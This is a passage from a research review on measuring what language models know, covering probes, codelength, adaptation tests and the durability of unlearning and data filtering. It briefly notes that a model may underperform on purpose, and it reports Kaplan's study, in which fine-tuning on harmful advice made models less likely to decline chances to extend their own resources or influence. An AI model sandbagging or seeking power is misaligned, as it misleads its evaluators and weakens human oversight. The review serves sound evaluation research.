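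Difficulty can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because all the answers K compares belong to the same question. The choice of wrong answers is a bigger concern. Earlier probes for truth were often tested on wrong answers that were easy to spot, such as the claim that hydrogen's atomic number is 34. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) replicated the results of one such study, with an average accuracy of up to 83%. When the false statements were replaced with ones that were plausible to the model, the highest average fell to 77%. On answers the models had written to trivia questions, the average was only 55–60%, depending on the model and layer.

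That last test was especially hard because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right about half the time, to find cases where it had some knowledge but still made mistakes. Gekhman and colleagues also used wrong answers that their models had generated, so their result doesn't depend on implausible alternatives. But they trained their probe mainly on facts that the model could already state. A probe may work well on firmly stored facts and poorly on uncertain ones, where people would most like a truth detector.

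### How much of the gap survives?

None of the later studies repeated the *Inside-Out* experiment. Villuri and colleagues tested logic and mazes, Armstrong and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, Ashuach and colleagues predicted success before the model had answered, and Servedio and colleagues judged answers one at a time. Together, their results make the 40% figure doubtful as a measure of the knowledge missing from models' outputs, but they don't establish the right figure.

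In the original results, the size of the gap depended on which external scorers were used for comparison. Llama's gap was only 14% because asking the model whether an answer was true worked well. With only the other two external scorers, the gap would have been considerably larger. A better question might shrink Gemma's gap in the same way. However, Gekhman and colleagues asked about obscure facts, which may be harder to elicit from models than the facts in standard tests. Probes also kept a small advantage in the logic task, as did a model's own representations on factual questions, so the true gap is probably not always zero.

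The models' failure to produce a correct answer in 1,000 attempts is a firmer finding, because it doesn't depend on which external scorer the researchers chose. Whether a fact the model never states counts as hidden does depend on that choice. If the model would pick the right answer from a list, the fact is hard to generate, but someone who sees only the outputs could still tell that the model knows it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a later paper by three of the *Inside-Out* researchers, suggests that the right prompt may elicit knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals.

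A direct test could use the same questions and candidate answers. K is a share of answer pairs, so a researcher could show the model each pair, ask which answer is correct, and ask again with the order reversed to cancel any preference for the first option. If the model's choices matched the probe's, the gap would come from asking the wrong question. If the probe still did better, the researcher would need to repeat the comparison with a probe that sees only the answers, to rule out that the probe was favoring certain wordings.

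*Inside-Out* measured only finished models, so its results don't show whether hidden knowledge grows or shrinks during pretraining. Running the pairwise test and the probe on a series of checkpoints would show whether the outputs catch up with the representations, as they did for verb agreement in Pythia, or whether part of the gap remains.

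## Which measure suits which judgement about knowledge?

The right measure depends on what someone means when they say a model knows something. They may mean that the model will give the answer when asked, or that it could do so with a better prompt or a little training. They may also mean that a probe can find the information in the model's representations, or that the way the model represents it has become stable.

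| What "the model knows this" can mean | Most direct measure | Controls it needs | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will say so when asked | Share of correct answers over several wordings | The score from guessing and shortcuts, and a test in the settings people will use | Taking a wrong answer for ignorance |
| It can be brought to say so | Best score over several prompts, or speed of learning from a few examples | The same prompts or training on a model that never learned it | Crediting the model with something the test taught it |
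| The information can be decoded | Probe score or codelength | An untrained model, random labels and the best reading of the outputs | Assuming that the model uses what the probe finds |
| Its way of representing the information has stopped changing | Subspace angle or CKA over several checkpoints | Probes refitted to the same checkpoint | Taking change for learning, or stability for knowledge |

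In the BERT study, F1 and codelength belong in the third row and the subspace angle belongs in the fourth, so none of the three directly measures what BERT would answer.

The difference between the first two rows matters most for rare facts. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested encoded only a few percentage points fewer of the rare facts than of the popular ones, but the gap in recall was often more than 25 points. A developer who looked only at the answers might add more text about rare facts, when training the model to retrieve the facts it already encodes could help more.

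A model may also underperform on purpose, so a wrong answer doesn't always mean that it lacks the knowledge.

### Adaptation tests

An adaptation test measures how quickly a model picks up an ability with a little training. The researcher fine-tunes the model on a few examples, tests it at intervals on new ones, and repeats the procedure with a model that never had the ability. If the first model reaches 80% accuracy after 40 steps and the comparison model needs 400, the earlier training has cut the number of steps needed by 90%.

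Fine-tuning provides a third kind of evidence, alongside behavioural and internal measures. It changes the model's weights before its outputs are measured, so it tests whether the model's own layers can learn to use the information they contain, whereas a probe tests only whether a separate classifier can.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, collected all three kinds of evidence from the same small transformers. They generated text from an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, from pairs of neighbouring tokens up to the whole sequence. After pretraining the models on the full grammar, they fine-tuned them on text that used only half the rules and tracked what happened to the other half, the deleted rules.

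| Point in fine-tuning | Deleted rules in the model's own text | Probe on text with deleted rules | Relearning, compared with an untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon after the outputs changed | Almost none | Almost always right | Much faster at the upper three levels, slower at the lowest |
| End of the run | Almost none | Information lost | Faster only at the top level |

The models stopped producing the deleted rules early, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt for orders of magnitude more steps. Someone who saw only text the models generated would have judged this stage identical to the later one, when the models could no longer interpret the rules.

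However, slow relearning can mean strong suppression instead of lost knowledge. Relearning began to slow while the probe was still almost always right, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable and the model had to undo that too. At the lowest level, relearning always took longer than learning from scratch. The relearning results also come from a single seed.

The representations seem to have been lost by accident during training. When Luo and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the outputs changed after about a third as many steps, but the representations degraded after about a ninth as many. The ninefold speedup suggests accumulated noise, because random drift grows with the square root of the number of steps, so steps three times as large cover the same distance in a ninth as many. Unlike the small late turns in BERT's subspaces, this drift eventually destroyed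 information.

The researchers found the same order of events in a 34-million-parameter model trained first on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French within 100 steps of the switch, but its representations of French degraded only later. It recovered French immediately if French text returned to its training before this degradation, and much more slowly if the text returned afterwards.

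### Is the knowledge gone?

Developers sometimes want a model not to know something, such as private text or dangerous biology. They can filter the relevant text out before pretraining or apply unlearning, which trains a finished model to behave as if it had never seen that text. Researchers can use filtered models to see what missing knowledge looks like on each measure.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared removing medical documents from the training data with removing individual medical tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The models had up to 1.8 billion parameters and were trained on filtered educational web text. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

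Probes separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in these filtered models as in an unfiltered one, but they did worse on the filtered models when the task was to separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the filtered models had learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones, which is enough to recognise medical text but not to tell one branch of medicine from another. A probe's success at detecting a broad topic is therefore poor evidence of knowledge about that topic.

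They also measured how much training on medical text each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss. At the largest size, the unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the model whose medical tokens they had removed, but it needed 13 times fewer tokens to catch up. The unlearned model therefore seemed to know the least about medicine when judged by its outputs, but had kept the most when judged by how fast it relearned.

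In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison using 6.9-billion-parameter models and questions about biology that could be relevant to weapons. Their first problem was that always choosing the longest of the four options scored 46% on the test, close to the score of about 50% at which they had stopped training the unfiltered model. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version with cloze scoring, in which the model sees each option without the others.

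The filtered models scored at chance on that version. On the multiple-choice version, they scored slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its representations of chosen text. Judged by question scores alone, the two approaches would have looked about equally effective.

Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly raised the scores of the circuit-breaking models but did not change those of the filtered models. Such articles are very unlikely to have taught the missing biology, so the rise is good evidence that the circuit-breaking models had kept it. The filtered models also resisted relearning through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. But they answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so they could use the missing facts when given them.

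Equal scores after unlearning can also hide differences between unlearning methods. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), models that all scored about 40% on a test of hazardous knowledge recovered at different speeds under the same further training.

Studies differ on how the amount of training needed for relearning changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed a smaller share of their pretraining tokens to catch up. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the share grew with model size. The protein models all had the same pretraining budget, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, so the two shares are not directly comparable.

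### When the test does the teaching

An adaptation test can teach a model what the test is meant to detect. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, using multiple-choice questions about invented authors that were created after the model they tested, Phi-1.5, was released. Fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 of these questions significantly raised its accuracy on questions about other authors, whom it had never read about. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. If an unlearned model had improved in the same way, a researcher could easily have concluded that its knowledge had come back.

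Prompts can also contain answers. Feng and colleagues considered a test in which a computer searches for a 100-token prompt that raises a model's score. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a prompt can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000 bits, or about 1,500. Recording the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 bits, or 1,430, so the prompt could in principle contain as much information as the result it produced. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend tests that add as little information as possible.

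Their caution applies to *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025). In the six-billion-parameter model Yi-6B, one unlearning method reduced accuracy on a set of abstracts and code from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on the same abstracts and code then restored accuracy to about 77%, but some of that gain may have come from learning the texts again. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model that had never seen them would show how much.

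Xu and colleagues also use internal measures, including CKA, to argue that the representations stayed largely intact. This only weakly supports their view that the model had kept the information, because Ding and colleagues found that CKA can stay high after a representation has lost much of its useful content. The internal measures were more helpful when Xu and colleagues made many unlearning requests in a row. Accuracy then collapsed on all kinds of text, and brief fine-tuning restored some models but not others. The representations differed between these two groups, but the collapsed scores did not show which models would recover.

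Besides relearning, researchers can look for remaining knowledge with probes or by checking how a model ranks cases. In the small network studied in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), training the other outputs was enough to weaken the output for one feature, but stronger probes could still find information about that feature. A weak output can also rank cases correctly, much as the small model that always answered "yes" ranked most logic problems correctly.

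### Internal readings that move while answers stay put

Two studies of training after pretraining tracked answers and internal measures across a series of models. In one, the internal measure changed but the answers did not seem to. In the other, the answers improved while the probe scores stayed flat.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. Kaplan then tested whether each model would turn down chances to extend its own resources or influence, and counted turning them down as the aligned answer. The internal measure was how far the model's representations had moved along a direction associated with power-seeking. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers. All changes are relative to the same model fine-tuned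 only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the answers | Internal reading, as a share of its full shift | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 points | 0.0 points |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers looked unaffected, although its internal measure had already shifted most of the way. With reasoning off, its answers had changed too. The disagreement was therefore largely between the model's answers with and without reasoning, and someone could have found it without access to the model's internals.

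The internal reading was sensitive but not specific. Fine-tuning on correct advice made the model's answers no less aligned, yet the shift it caused in the reading was about twice the additional shift caused by harmful content. A shift along a direction named "power-seeking" therefore shows that something in the model has changed, but does not establish that the model has become more power-seeking. Isolating the effect of the harmful answers required a comparison with a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions.

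Kaplan also measured the noise in the internal readings. Readings from two fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed differed by up to about 20% of the full shift, whereas changing the test prompts changed them by 1% to 3%. Error bars based only on variation between prompts would have been far too small.

To measure noise in the answers, Kaplan put every question to every model twice. Because nothing had changed between the two samples, any difference was noise, typically about 3 percentage points. This let Kaplan state the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time (2.8 standard errors). It was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B. A flat curve of task scores needs the same kind of statement, such as "no change larger than 3 points", because a flat curve may only mean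 that the test was too small.

### Answers that improve while probe scores stay flat

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied 13 checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On school maths problems, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta conclude that the model could already solve these problems and that training made it more likely to choose a good solution first.

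The wide coverage at the earliest checkpoint supports this, but the rise in coverage is tiny, from 121 to 124 of the test's 128 problems solved. The earliest checkpoint also comes from step 200 of the reinforcement learning, so the comparison leaves out any earlier gains.

The internal measure came from probes trained to detect arithmetic mistakes planted in the model's worked solutions. A probe's score was the share of pairs, one with a mistake and one without, that it ranked correctly. For one type of mistake, this share stayed between 79.8% and 84.0% at all 13 checkpoints. The shares for the two other types were about as stable.

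A flat result like this could mean that the method can't detect change, so Bangera and Gupta tested it by training probes to tell early checkpoints from late ones. The probes ranked 93% of pairs correctly from the representation of the final answer, but did little better than chance from the intermediate steps of the solution. Training had therefore clearly changed the representation of the answer, but a linear probe could find little change in the steps before it.

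The study is good evidence that mistakes did not become easier for a probe to detect, but weaker evidence that the model's reasoning stayed the same. Bangera and Gupta did not measure codelength, so they could have missed a change like the late one in BERT. Detecting a planted mistake is also different from solving a problem. When they repeated the test with about a fifth more examples of one kind, the share of pairs the probes ranked correctly rose by about 10 percentage points, which was more than it changed between the first and last training checkpoints.

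### A worked case

An evaluator has two late checkpoints from one training run. A probe for whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural has the same F1 on both. At the later checkpoint, the codelength is 20% shorter and the task subspace has turned by 15 degrees. The evaluator wants to know whether the model has learned more about grammatical number. They can run six checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

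1. Refit the probes. The evaluator trains several probes on each checkpoint, using a different sample of sentences each time. If the codelengths for one checkpoint vary by 20%, there is no reliable fall to explain. If the angles between them are about 15 degrees, there is no reliable turn either. If those angles are only 9 degrees, about 12 degrees of real change remain, because the cosines of independent turns roughly multiply, and cos 15° / cos 9° ≈ cos 12°. The evaluator may then say that the direction has moved, but not that the model has learned anything.

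2. Try random labels. The evaluator gives each word a random label and computes the codelength again. If it also falls by 20%, the later representations are easier for a probe to learn from in general, and the result says nothing special about number. If only the code for the real labels becomes shorter, number itself has become easier to decode.

3. Split the codelength into the bits for the labels and the bits for the probe. If the labels take fewer bits, the probe's probabilities on new sentences should have improved too. If only the probe takes fewer, they may not have. Both outcomes license a claim about decoding and neither licenses one about the model's behaviour.

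4. Test the model's own predictions. The evaluator gives both checkpoints phrases such as "The teachers near the desk" and compares the log-probabilities of "are" and "is", averaging over neighbouring checkpoints. If the right verb's lead has grown, the model has become better at agreement and the flat F1 missed it. If the lead has not changed, the evaluator may say that any improvement is smaller than the test could detect.

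5. Run an adaptation test. The evaluator fine-tunes both checkpoints, and an untrained network, on the same 50 questions about whether a subject is singular or plural. Later checkpoints can be easier or harder to fine-tune for other reasons, so both also need an unrelated task for comparison. If the later checkpoint learns faster only on grammatical number, the property has become easier for the model to learn to use. If there is no difference, the shorter code may have helped only the probe.

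6. Change the number inside the model. At each checkpoint, the evaluator flips the subject from singular to plural at the point where the model chooses the verb, and subtracts the effect of a random edit of the same size. If the remaining effect on the verb is larger at the later checkpoint, the model has come to rely more on this information. If it is the same, the evaluator has no evidence of greater reliance.

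If the shorter codelength still holds after the first three checks, and the last three show no difference between the checkpoints, the evaluator can report that grammatical number has become easier to decode, with an upper bound on how much the model's behaviour could have changed. That would be a finding about the representations, but it would not justify training the model for longer to improve its grammar.

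An evaluator with time for only one check should choose the fourth, because it measures the model's behaviour directly and needs no probe. The 15-degree turn cannot answer the question in any of these cases. It is relevant to whether the representation has settled, but the evaluator needs several later checkpoints to judge that. If the angles between the directions at those checkpoints are no larger than the angles between refitted probes, the evaluator can say that the direction has stopped moving, within the precision of the probe.
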